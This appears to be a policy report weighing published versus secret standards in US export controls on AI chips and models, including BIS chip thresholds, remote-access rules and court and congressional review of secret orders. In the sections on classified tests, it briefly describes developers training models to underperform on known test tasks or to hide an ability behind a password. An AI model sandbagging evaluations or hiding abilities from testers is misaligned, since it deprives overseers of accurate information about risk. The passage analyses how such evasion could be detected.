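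The remaining disagreement is about how long the early period lasts. If every new model brings unforeseen dangers, officials can always call the latest case exceptional. Such dangers may be a good reason to keep revising the tests, but officials can still publish who can declare an emergency, how long an order lasts before someone must renew it, and when they must give their reasons.

### Objections to the power itself

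Some critics think publishing the standards would not solve the main problem, because the government should not decide which AI models people may use. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Preston Byrne, who argues that using a language model is a form of expression and that Congress probably has no power to control how ordinary people do it. On this view, a public standard for licensing models would be like a public standard for licensing newspapers, which would tell editors how to get permission they should not need.

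Ball's position is more qualified. According to thezvi's summary, he believes that restricting access to frontier AI is fundamentally incompatible with a democratic republic, and that society can solve the technology's problems only by releasing models widely and improving safeguards over time. He has a professional stake in the question. In July, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) identified him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which has an interest in being free to release its models.

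Yet Ball supports some regulation, and in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* he calls for a law that constrains both the companies and the government. He compares the order against Anthropic to an imaginary government that has no system for approving drugs and suddenly bans one after some patients fall ill. The real Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in statute. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal.

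Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argued that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Government-supervised private auditors could then check how a company manages its risks, and officials would not have to approve each new model. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk is acceptable, but technical bodies would work out how to measure it.

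This proposal reflects Ball's view that officials judged the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June with little time, little technical knowledge and a prejudice against the company. Publishing a standard would not have made the same officials more expert or more neutral.

Creating an independent regulator may not solve that problem either. Around the time the controls on Fable 5 ended, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The President could therefore probably dismiss the leaders of a new AI regulator, even if they applied published standards.

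The objection has good replies. thezvi predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use AI models, it would try to stop companies from training them instead. Regulating companies rather than models still requires public standards, because an auditor needs something to judge a company against. An audit of a company's general practices may also be too slow when one of its models turns out to be dangerous.

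People who reject the power altogether have their own reason to want publication, because anyone who wants to show that the framework is a licensing system in disguise has to be able to read it. In June, before Lutnick's letter became public, Ball complained that there was "no actual policy to criticize."

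## Whether published thresholds help evasion

Defenders of secrecy warn that once a government publishes a limit, companies will build products just below it. AI chips are a good test of this warning because BIS has controlled them through both published limits and private letters. Nvidia did build chips to fit the published limits, but the way BIS combined those limits contributed more to the problem than publishing them did.

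### The October 2022 limits and the A800

Under its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

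Both measures matter for AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip that calculates quickly but communicates slowly is idle part of the time.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering one of them. Fortune (2023) reported that the company adapted its leading A100 and H100 chips for China by keeping the data transfer rate below the limit, and sold the new versions as the A800 and H800. The A800's rate was 400 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

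In a statement to Reuters carried by The Express Tribune, Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it." The rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the restricted speed, so BIS had foreseen that a company might slow a chip with software that the buyer could remove. But the rule still allowed the simpler option of making a chip permanently slower.

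### The 2023 revision and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." The bureau dropped the transfer rate from its revised limits, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted the chip. It also added a measure called performance density, which compares the processing score with the chip's area. Without this measure, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones that together were equally powerful.

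For data-centre chips going to China, the new limits worked as follows.

| Processing score | No licence or notice needed | Notice to BIS needed | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | None | None |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | Density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density of 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | Density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Density of 5.92 or more |
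| 4,800 or more | None | None | Any density |

In 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it met two criteria. From 2023, a high processing score alone was enough to require one, and a lower score could be too if the chip's performance density was high. A designer who wanted to sell to China without a licence therefore had to give up processing power.

Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the revised limits. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that it is one-sixth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and write that it marked the upper limit of what Chinese firms could legally buy until January 2026. The revised limits were as public as the old ones, but a company could no longer meet them with a chip that was nearly as good for training as the restricted ones.

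Publication also helped BIS find mistakes. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, said in a public briefing that companies had already sent more than 100 questions about the 2022 rule (Kendler, 2022). BIS later received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. One commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation," so two engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed and rewrote the formula.

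BIS consulted its committees of outside technical experts before issuing the 2022 rule, and the published rule still contained the ambiguity. This weakens the argument, which a defender of secrecy could make, that BIS can consult those committees in closed session and does not need to ask everyone.

### Evasion or compliance

If a city taxes buildings of more than five storeys, a builder who stops at five complies with the rule, while one who hides a sixth storey behind a false roof evades it. In the same sense, Nvidia complied with export controls when it sold the A800 and H800 openly and said which limit they met. A smuggler who sends A100s to China through a shell company in a third country evades those controls.

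A chip redesigned to fall below a published threshold complies with the rule but may still defeat its purpose. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and the A800 defeated that purpose because the redesign gave up little of the chip's usefulness for training. The H20 gave up much more. BIS has said that it wants its controls to be as focused as possible and to avoid impairing civilian trade, so a threshold is partly meant to allow the sale of weaker chips.

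Officials can fix a poor threshold by changing it, as BIS did after a year, although Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s in the meantime and BIS could not take them back. Stopping smuggling instead requires inspections and penalties. Hiding the threshold would do little to stop it, because smugglers can tell which chips are restricted from what ordinary dealers refuse to sell.

### Limits sent by letter

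When BIS sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, both companies announced the new restrictions within days. Fortune reports that Nvidia told investors the restrictions put $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China at risk. Securities law requires publicly traded companies to disclose events that would matter to investors, and a loss of that size qualified. When the government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia again had to report the restriction, along with a charge of several billion dollars.

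These disclosures were uneven because they were a side effect of investor protection. Investors learned which products were affected and how much money was at stake, but a company has no duty to explain the government's evidence and may not know what that evidence is. A letter that affects only minor sales may never become public, and a developer without publicly traded shares may have no duty to report one.

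A letter probably does not prevent a company from designing around a limit, because BIS has to tell the company what it may not sell. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. If it meant the calendar quarter, production began after the August letter but before BIS published its rule in October, so Nvidia probably relied on the letter for its design. If it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended in late October, production could have started after the rule came out. In either case, Nvidia had received the letter and was the company best able to design around the limit.

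If BIS hid the limit even from Nvidia and only approved or refused each design, Nvidia could still find the limit by asking about different designs. Suppose Nvidia knows only that the limit on data transfer is between 0 and 800 gigabytes per second. It asks about a chip at 400, then at 200 or 600 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after five answers it knows the limit to within 25 gigabytes per second.

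Officials could prevent this by refusing to answer questions about designs that do not yet exist. They could also replace the number with a judgement about whether a chip is useful for training advanced AI. A judgement is harder to design around, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to make the chip less useful for training. But a company might then spend years and a lot of money developing a chip before learning that it could not sell it.

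Letters can also make published limits less reliable. The H20 complied with the 2023 limits, yet the government restricted it by letter in 2025. Officials may have had good reasons, such as evidence that the chip was more useful than they had expected, but the decision still gives companies less reason to trust future published limits.

### Bargains outside the rules

In 2025, the government also agreed to let chip sales to China go ahead in return for a share of the revenue. The terms and legal basis were disputed. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. The government could argue that a company had offered the payment voluntarily, but a company that needs a licence is in a weak position to refuse.

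Nobody can design a chip to get around such a bargain, but the payment does not change what a chip can do. A share of the revenue could not make chips safe to sell if they were too dangerous, and it is unclear why the companies had to pay if the chips were already safe enough. Officials may, for example, have thought the risk was small and the money worth having. Outsiders would need to see the terms and the security assessment to judge any such explanation.

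The chip agreements with Gulf states raise a similar problem, because their security conditions work much like rules once in force, even though a government may have to negotiate them privately. If one country gets a large supply of chips by promising to inspect its data centres every month, a neighbour that wants the same treatment has to know about the inspections before it can offer them. Publishing the condition would not show a smuggler how to avoid an inspection, as long as the dates stayed secret.

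### The H200 rule

Until January 2026, U.S. officials normally refused applications to sell chips as powerful as the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets them review applications case by case if the chip is below published limits for processing performance and memory bandwidth.

BIS attached conditions that make it hard to repeat what Nvidia did with the A800. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes anything a company designs afterwards to fit the limits. The applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before export.

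The rule also caps sales to China at half the number of units of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for the Chinese market has no American shipments, so its cap is zero. BIS published all these conditions, and knowing them does not help a company avoid them.

The rule has other weaknesses. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let Chinese firms buy almost a million H200s, and they doubt that American officials can verify what happens to the chips once they are in China. A buyer could pass or rent them to a military laboratory. These are serious objections to allowing the sales, but keeping the limits secret would not solve either problem.

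Sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. People can still object to raising money from a security control, but because they can see the rate and who pays it, they can challenge the policy more easily than a privately negotiated share of revenue. The individual licences remain confidential.

### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that use restricted chips without importing them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS's 2009 advisory opinion on the cloud had also placed supplying computing power outside export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent time on them in, say, Malaysia.

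This is perhaps the best example of a published position helping companies avoid the aim of a control. But cloud providers needed to know whether they were breaking the law, and BIS could hardly have kept the answer from them for more than a decade. Publication also prompted a commenter on the 2022 rule to warn BIS that Chinese users could get around it by renting computers abroad. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, but took another three years to act. That delay may have done more harm than publishing its legal opinions did.

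The licence requirement for data centres applies if the chip supplier knows that a centre will provide Chinese or other restricted companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million. That equals 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each, or about 571 chips scoring 21,000 each, the limit in the January rule.

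An obvious way around the threshold is to split the work between data centres. A company could rent chips with a combined score of 10 million at each of three centres and stay under the limit at all of them. BIS anticipated this by adding together the scores of chips in "linked data centers," which share resources and balance work between them. The company could choose unlinked centres, but would then find it harder to use them as one large computer.

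Tang and Tran point out that a general weakness of such thresholds is that a customer can spread work across many small rentals or accounts. Some experts they consulted said that if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, officials might need a threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to watch many more customers, including university researchers and start-ups, and compare their payments and patterns of use. Whether or not officials publish the threshold, they have to choose between missing some divided jobs and intruding on many harmless ones.

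Officials can publish a threshold and still keep their detection methods secret. Drivers need to know the speed limit but not where the police will be tomorrow. Similarly, a data centre operator needs to know that it must apply for a licence above 12 million, but officials don't have to reveal which pattern of payments would make them suspect that three customers are really one.

A company could also abuse the published exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to suggest products, by describing a cluster as a shopping system and using it to train a military model. But honest shops couldn't use the exception if it were secret, so checking what the cluster does is the better protection.

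Unclear rules can weaken a control. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls issued in the last days of the Biden administration. A year later, BIS issued guidance explaining that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement was older than the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An exporter who had misunderstood this might have sent restricted chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary without intending to evade the controls.

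### Secret questions and public categories

Secrecy is more useful for testing models than for measuring chips. A set of test questions loses its value once developers have seen it, but knowing the formula for a chip's processing score does not make a powerful chip score badly.

Disclosing the category of ability to be tested is different. Suppose officials announce that they will test whether a model can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. A developer that wants a low score could make its model worse at both tasks in general. Like Nvidia with the H20, the developer would have had to give up the ability itself, and the model would be less dangerous, as officials wanted.

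Publishing a test's category could occasionally reveal too much. If officials disclosed a test for attacks on one model of water pump, an enemy might infer that the pump has a weakness. Officials should therefore describe the category more generally, for example as attacks on industrial equipment. The executive order on frontier models already discloses that the classified test concerns cyber abilities, and a somewhat more detailed description would probably do little harm.

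It is harder to say whether officials should publish the threshold, meaning the score at which a model becomes covered. Suppose the threshold is 40 per cent of the hidden tasks. A developer could write similar tasks and train its model until it solved 38 per cent. If the hidden tasks represent the category well, the model would be slightly below the level that worries officials. If they are a poor sample, for instance because they all involve one programming language, the model could be much better at hacking than its score suggests. Publishing the threshold is therefore safer when the test is good. Officials with a weak test have a reason to keep the threshold secret for a while, but they should also trust the results less.

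Some forms of cheating would also work against a secret test. For example, a developer could train a model to hide an ability unless the user types a password. Officials who suspected this would need to examine the model more closely, perhaps by retraining a copy to see whether the ability reappears.

### A public screen with a classified test

Officials could combine the two approaches by publishing simple criteria for which models developers must submit, and using a classified test to decide whether a submitted model is dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced something similar for chips in 2023. A company whose chip fell in the published middle range had to notify BIS before exporting it to China. Several agencies then had 25 days to assess the risk, after which the company learned whether it could go ahead. The company knew in advance that it had to notify BIS and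 how long it would wait, but it could not predict the decision.

For AI models, the screen should use something developers can measure themselves, such as the computing power used in training. It should be broad, because a dangerous model that the screen misses never reaches the classified test. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and five are dangerous. A narrow screen flags ten models for review, including four of the dangerous ones, while a broader screen flags 30, including all five. The broader screen catches one more dangerous model but requires 20 more reviews, which at 30 days each could add a combined 600 days of delay. People can debate publicly whether that is worthwhile without seeing any test questions.

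Developers would try to stay below a published computing-power threshold. A fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, in two years a developer could match today's performance with an eighth of the computing power, so officials would have to lower the threshold regularly.

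Officials could also learn from the mistake of 2022 and review any model that exceeded either of two limits, such as one on computing power and one on its score on a public set of practice tasks. A developer that found a way to train a strong hacking model with less computing power would stay below the first limit but could still exceed the second. Because the practice tasks would be public, the developer might train the model to do badly on them, so officials would also need the power to review a model that was under both limits. If they had to give a written reason each time, they would be less likely to use that power as a substitute for the limits.

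The classified test would need protection from repeated guessing, which could also reveal a hidden chip limit. A developer could submit ten slightly different versions of a model and compare the results. Officials could limit attempts, change some questions each time and report only a broad result, such as well below the threshold, near it or above it. They could still tell the developer which kind of ability caused concern, so it could work on the right safeguards.

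Officials could also publish questions after retiring them, once the software's owners had fixed any flaws involved. Outside experts could then judge how well the questions had measured hacking ability, and a developer whose model had failed could point out faulty questions.

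## Whether courts and Congress can check a secret decision

Judges and members of the relevant congressional committees can read classified evidence in private, so in principle they could catch a mistaken or vindictive agency order without revealing anything to foreign intelligence services. Defenders of secrecy can therefore agree that someone outside an agency should check its decisions, but deny that it has to be the public. If these checks worked well, there would be much less need to publish the reasons and evidence for an order, although companies would still need to know the rule. But American export law gives judges unusually little power over such orders, and Congress receives regular reports on only some of them.

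### The claims that export law leaves open

People usually challenge federal agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court strike down a decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious," for instance because officials got the facts wrong or did not explain their reasoning. On August 7, a judge in Washington temporarily stopped the Defense Department from treating WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, as a "Chinese military company," after finding factual flaws in all three of the department's reasons (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

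WuXi could not have used that argument against an is-informed letter. Section 4821 of title 50, U.S. Code, part of ECRA, exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on making regulations, deciding cases, and judicial review. If BIS based a letter on a misread test result, the recipient could not ask a court to cancel the letter for that reason alone. ECRA does guarantee a hearing before the Commerce Department imposes a civil penalty. A company could therefore disobey the letter and then contest the fine, but it would risk criminal prosecution.

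The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Export controls depend on intelligence and on predictions about foreign governments that judges are poorly placed to evaluate, and exporters could use lawsuits to delay urgent controls. But courts already defer heavily to officials on such matters, and WuXi's case suggests that some national-security decisions fail even this lenient review, which ECRA removes entirely.

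A company that receives a letter can still bring other kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the company has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was unreasonable | Officials misread the facts or gave no adequate reason | ECRA rules out this kind of review |
| Officials exceeded their statutory powers | They broke a limit that Congress set | A doubtful reading of the statute is usually not enough |
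| Officials denied the company due process | They took away something the Constitution protects without fair notice and a chance to reply | Courts do not protect every business interest, and urgency can justify acting first |
| Officials punished the company's speech | Its speech was a reason for the order | Officials who keep their reasons private leave little evidence of their motives |

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second claim to cases in which an agency does something a statute specifically prohibits. Some challengers try to avoid this limit by arguing that officials who exceed their statutory powers also violate the constitutional separation of powers. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, three panels of the D.C. Circuit have rejected that argument. For example, another post on the blog recounts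 that recipients of foreign aid could not bring such a claim when the administration withheld money that Congress had appropriated.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models shows how the exemption can limit a company's legal challenge. In February and March 2026, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that officials had acted arbitrarily, denied the company due process and punished it for criticising them, but she rejected its separation-of-powers claim. If the same officials had acted through an export-control letter, Anthropic could not have argued that they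 acted arbitrarily.

The company might also have struggled to prove retaliation. The judge relied heavily on what officials said publicly, including their complaints about the company's "arrogance." A court has much less evidence when officials send a private letter and say nothing else.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up and Anthropic customer, brought the first challenge to the June 2026 letter. It sued in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company had been building Fable 5 into its products, which draft legal documents and manage cases. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model.

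Legion first had to show that the government had caused its loss. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and only obeyed an order under threat. The government could answer that the letter let Americans keep using Fable 5 and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. That answer is weaker against Legion than against most American customers, because Legion employs developers in Canada, whom the order did cover.

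Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, and that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The classification argument is weak by itself, since an item that is not on the control list can still need a licence because of its likely use. The company also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". This argument may fit the Supreme Court's narrow test better, because ECRA specifically forbids using its emerging-technology power on such materials, whereas whether access counts as an export depends on how one reads a definition. But a court would have to accept that an AI model is more like a book or film than a machine.

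According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcing it. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit began. That left no order to cancel, which gave the government a good argument that the case was moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make any difference.

Legion could reply by invoking an exception that lets courts decide a dispute that is over if it was too short for them to hear in time and the same party can reasonably expect it to happen again. An 18-day order is short, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. It would be harder to show that he is likely to do so, since he has said that Anthropic did what the government asked.

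Whatever happens to Legion's case, courts may rule too late to check a BIS order. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer of laser sensors, sued the Defense Department in May 2024 and waited until August 2026 for a ruling from the D.C. Circuit. BIS can impose an order, negotiate concessions and lift the order in a small fraction of that time. Legion could sue only because Anthropic announced the order. If a developer obeys a letter quietly, its customers may never find out that the government caused their loss.

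### A right to see the unclassified evidence

The most useful precedent for a company facing a secret decision is the case of Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens. In 2012, Ralls bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviewed the purchase, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Officials did not show Ralls their evidence.

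Congress had barred courts from reviewing a President's decision to block an investment. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could still decide whether the procedure had been fair. Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer that evidence before the President decided. Officials could withhold the classified evidence. The court did not decide whether Ralls's wind farms were a security risk, and Ralls settled with the government the following year.

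The committee also shows that an agency can keep cases confidential without hiding how it works overall. It does not publish companies' filings, but it reports each year how many it received, how many it investigated and how many the companies withdrew, broken down by industry and by the investor's country. A lawyer can see from these figures whether investigations are becoming more common, without learning who is under investigation. BIS publishes no comparable figures for is-informed letters.

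The D.C. Circuit applied *Ralls* and similar cases to the list of Chinese military companies in August 2026. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that officials should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing the company. The government argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to China, but it did not explain why Hesai in particular would do so, and officials had already listed the company once. The government also argued that the mistake was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. Garcia rejected this argument too, partly because Hesai could not respond to evidence it had not seen.

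An AI developer that wanted the same treatment would first have to show that a letter deprived it of something the Constitution protects. Hesai relied on damage to its reputation combined with the loss of its right to compete for government contracts. This argument is weakest for a letter that stays secret, because such a letter does not damage anyone's reputation.

The developer could instead rely on its property rights, as Ralls did, by pointing to its model and customer contracts. The government could cite old Supreme Court rulings that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That argument would be fairly strong against a company that wanted to sell chips to China, but weaker against Anthropic, which also had to stop its own foreign employees in the United States from using its models.

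The developer would then have to argue about timing, on which courts disagreed in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. The California judge found no emergency that could excuse the lack of advance notice. Officials had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. The company learned of this fear only through the lawsuit, and then presented undisputed evidence that it has no access to its models once the department has deployed them. The judge concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up this "core misunderstanding" if officials had told it in time. The record also contained nothing that needed protecting, since the government put all of it on the court's public docket.

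A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on a related order under a different statute. That statute lets officials delay notice in urgent cases. The majority found the procedure fair because the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let the company contest them. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. One of the three judges dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was ongoing in November.

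In both rulings, the court assumed that a company must learn the government's reasons at some point. *Ralls* would therefore probably help an American developer that received a letter like the one in June, but perhaps only after the letter had taken effect. BIS could plausibly claim urgency, because people can exploit a jailbreak within hours. It would then have to disclose unclassified evidence, such as the researchers' report, but not any intelligence about foreign hackers. A foreign developer with no presence in the United States might have no such right. Customers like Legion might not either, because courts seldom require a hearing for people an order harms indirectly.

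### When only the judge sees the evidence

Classified evidence poses a harder problem because the company can't answer it. The drone manufacturer DJI faced this in its own lawsuit over the Defense Department's list. Judge Garcia (2026) recounts in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that officials gave the company a report with the entire explanation for one key finding blacked out. They gave the full version privately to the trial judge, who ruled against DJI without reading it.

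The appeals court partly reversed that ruling in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reported that a judge would now examine the classified evidence for the first time, while DJI remained on the list, where officials had first placed it in October 2022. A judge's access to secret evidence protects a company only if the judge examines it, and even a careful judge may miss a technical mistake that the company would have noticed.

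The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a better test of closed review, because its main job is reading secret evidence. Congress created it in 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected spies. Its members are ordinary federal judges, so they are independent of the agencies they supervise. But for most of the court's history, they heard almost only from the government.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's best-known failure was approving the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, one of Goitein's examples of secret law. The Patriot Act let the government obtain records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that nearly all phone records were relevant, because investigators might have to search the whole collection to find a few useful calls. No opposing lawyer was there to argue that this reading made the word meaningless. The court did not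 write an opinion fully explaining its reasoning until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed the programme.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York heard both sides in public and ruled that the Act did not authorise the programme. The secret court's view was arguable, since one trial judge had agreed with it in an open case, but for seven years nobody outside the government had a chance to challenge it.

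The secret court was better at enforcing its own rules. In 2009, the government admitted that the NSA had been searching the phone records in ways the court had prohibited. For several months afterward, a judge made the agency get approval for individual searches. Closed review can evidently restrain an agency when the rules are clear and someone reports a violation, but it is less dependable when judges have to decide what the law means after hearing only one side.

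Congress responded to both problems in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Officials must now review every opinion containing a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as they can. If they withhold an opinion on security grounds, they must publish a summary. The court must also consider appointing an outside lawyer with a clearance when a case raises a new or significant legal question.

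Publication has given legislators evidence they could act on. In May 2023, officials released a court opinion from the previous year describing improper searches by the FBI in a different surveillance programme. Agents had looked for information on protesters and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. When Congress renewed the programme in 2024, it tightened the rules on such searches. Officials still decide what to black out, and the public waited 13 months for this opinion, but that was much faster than waiting for a leak.

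### What Congress can find out

Legislators can question officials directly, as they did about the order against Anthropic at a House budget hearing in July. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Commerce Department can therefore issue a letter without the check that a licence application gets from people who already have clearances and have no duty to defend the department. This weakens the claim that insiders can be relied on to catch mistakes.

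Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, handled such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought Fable 5's original safeguards were extremely strong. Both accounts could be true if, for example, other officials had evidence the researchers had not seen. The committee could only settle this by reading CAISI's assessment, which it could do in private.

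Asked in the hearing's public session what would make the next developer come forward under the voluntary review framework, Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," and said developers knew that BIS could use them on a company that bypassed the executive order's process. This unusually direct answer is good evidence for critics who think export controls make the framework compulsory in practice.

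Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement. The agency was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Control over that money may be Congress's strongest source of influence, because officials can ignore a question more easily than a budget cut.

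Regular reports would be more reliable than occasional hearings, but the yearly report to the two committees under the export-control transparency act of 2025 covers only licensing decisions about certain restricted parties in arms-embargoed countries. The June order was a new licence requirement for an American company, so the report would not include it. It would also leave out a sale of AI chips to a Chinese buyer that is not on one of the relevant lists. President Trump signed the act in August 2025, and the first report was due within a year. Since the case details are confidential, the public would probably learn of a late or incomplete report only if a legislator complained.

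Legislators who see secret information may be unable to use it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act to justify its phone-records programme. In 2011 they warned that Americans would be angry to learn of the interpretation, but they could not say what it was, and Congress renewed the law. Senator Warren and Representative Meeks were in a similar position in 2026, when they warned about a chip licence whose details they could not disclose.

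Members of Congress can avoid that difficulty by asking for unclassified answers, as five Democratic senators did in August when they wrote to the administration about its controls on AI models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) quotes their argument that officials who use powers delegated by Congress must keep it "fully apprised." The senators set a 30-day deadline but couldn't enforce it, because a handful of senators from the minority party can't issue a subpoena. If they received an answer, it didn't make the review framework public. Nearly two months after the deadline, officials were still refusing to release any of the 30 records about the framework.

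### What closed oversight needs

A closed reviewer can review a decision only if it knows the decision exists. At present, that depends largely on the company that receives a letter, which may keep quiet to stay on good terms with BIS. Congress could require BIS to send every is-informed letter to the relevant committees within a week, with its legal basis and a summary of the evidence. The risk of leaks would be modest, because a letter like the one in June does not describe the jailbreak. The committees would see informal requests to delay a model only if officials also had to record and report them.

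The reviewer then needs to hear from someone who disagrees with the government. The company is usually the best choice because it knows its own model. If the evidence is classified, a lawyer with a clearance could respond to it without showing it to the company. But the lawyer might miss a technical error that the company could catch, so officials should also give the company an unclassified summary that is specific enough to answer.

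Judges and legislators will also need technical help. If the government claims that a model is unusually good at hacking, a judge can't easily tell whether other models would have passed the same test. CAISI has the right skills, but it belongs to the department that issues the letters, and it has been losing independence. A laboratory that reports to the court or to Congress would be a more credible adviser. Security officials would reasonably worry about giving another organisation access to dangerous test material, so the laboratory would need the same protections as the government's own testers.

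Speed matters as much as access, because a ruling two years later does little for a company that has already given in or for customers who have moved to another product. An emergency order could expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. BIS could still act within hours, but it could not leave an order in place indefinitely while it negotiated. But a judge who fears being responsible for a disaster might approve every extension. Publishing how many orders the court had extended, narrowed or ended would help outsiders notice this, although a high approval rate could also mean that officials were bringing only strong cases.

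None of this would justify keeping legal interpretations secret. If Commerce believes that letting a foreigner query an AI model is an export, that view affects every company that offers such a model, and most of them will never take part in a case where a judge considers it. The department could publish the interpretation, and any ruling on it, while the judge examined the evidence about a particular model in private.

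## What arms, nuclear and encryption controls disclose

Governments controlled trade in weapons, nuclear technology and encryption long before they controlled AI. They have usually published the rules and kept evidence about particular buyers secret, but they differ in how much they disclose about individual decisions. The main disputes over secrecy began when officials concealed approvals or the standard they used to grant them.

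### Public lists and private refusals

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its lists are public, and each member applies them through its own law. The UK government (2025), for example, marks entries in its control list with a letter showing which international list they came from, such as W for Wassenaar.

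Members also tell each other about licences they refuse, but keep those notices from the public. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), a member that refuses a licence to export a sensitive item should notify the others within 30 days and must do so within 60. The notice can include the buyer's name and address, the stated use and the reason for refusal. For less sensitive goods, members report their refusals in aggregate twice a year.

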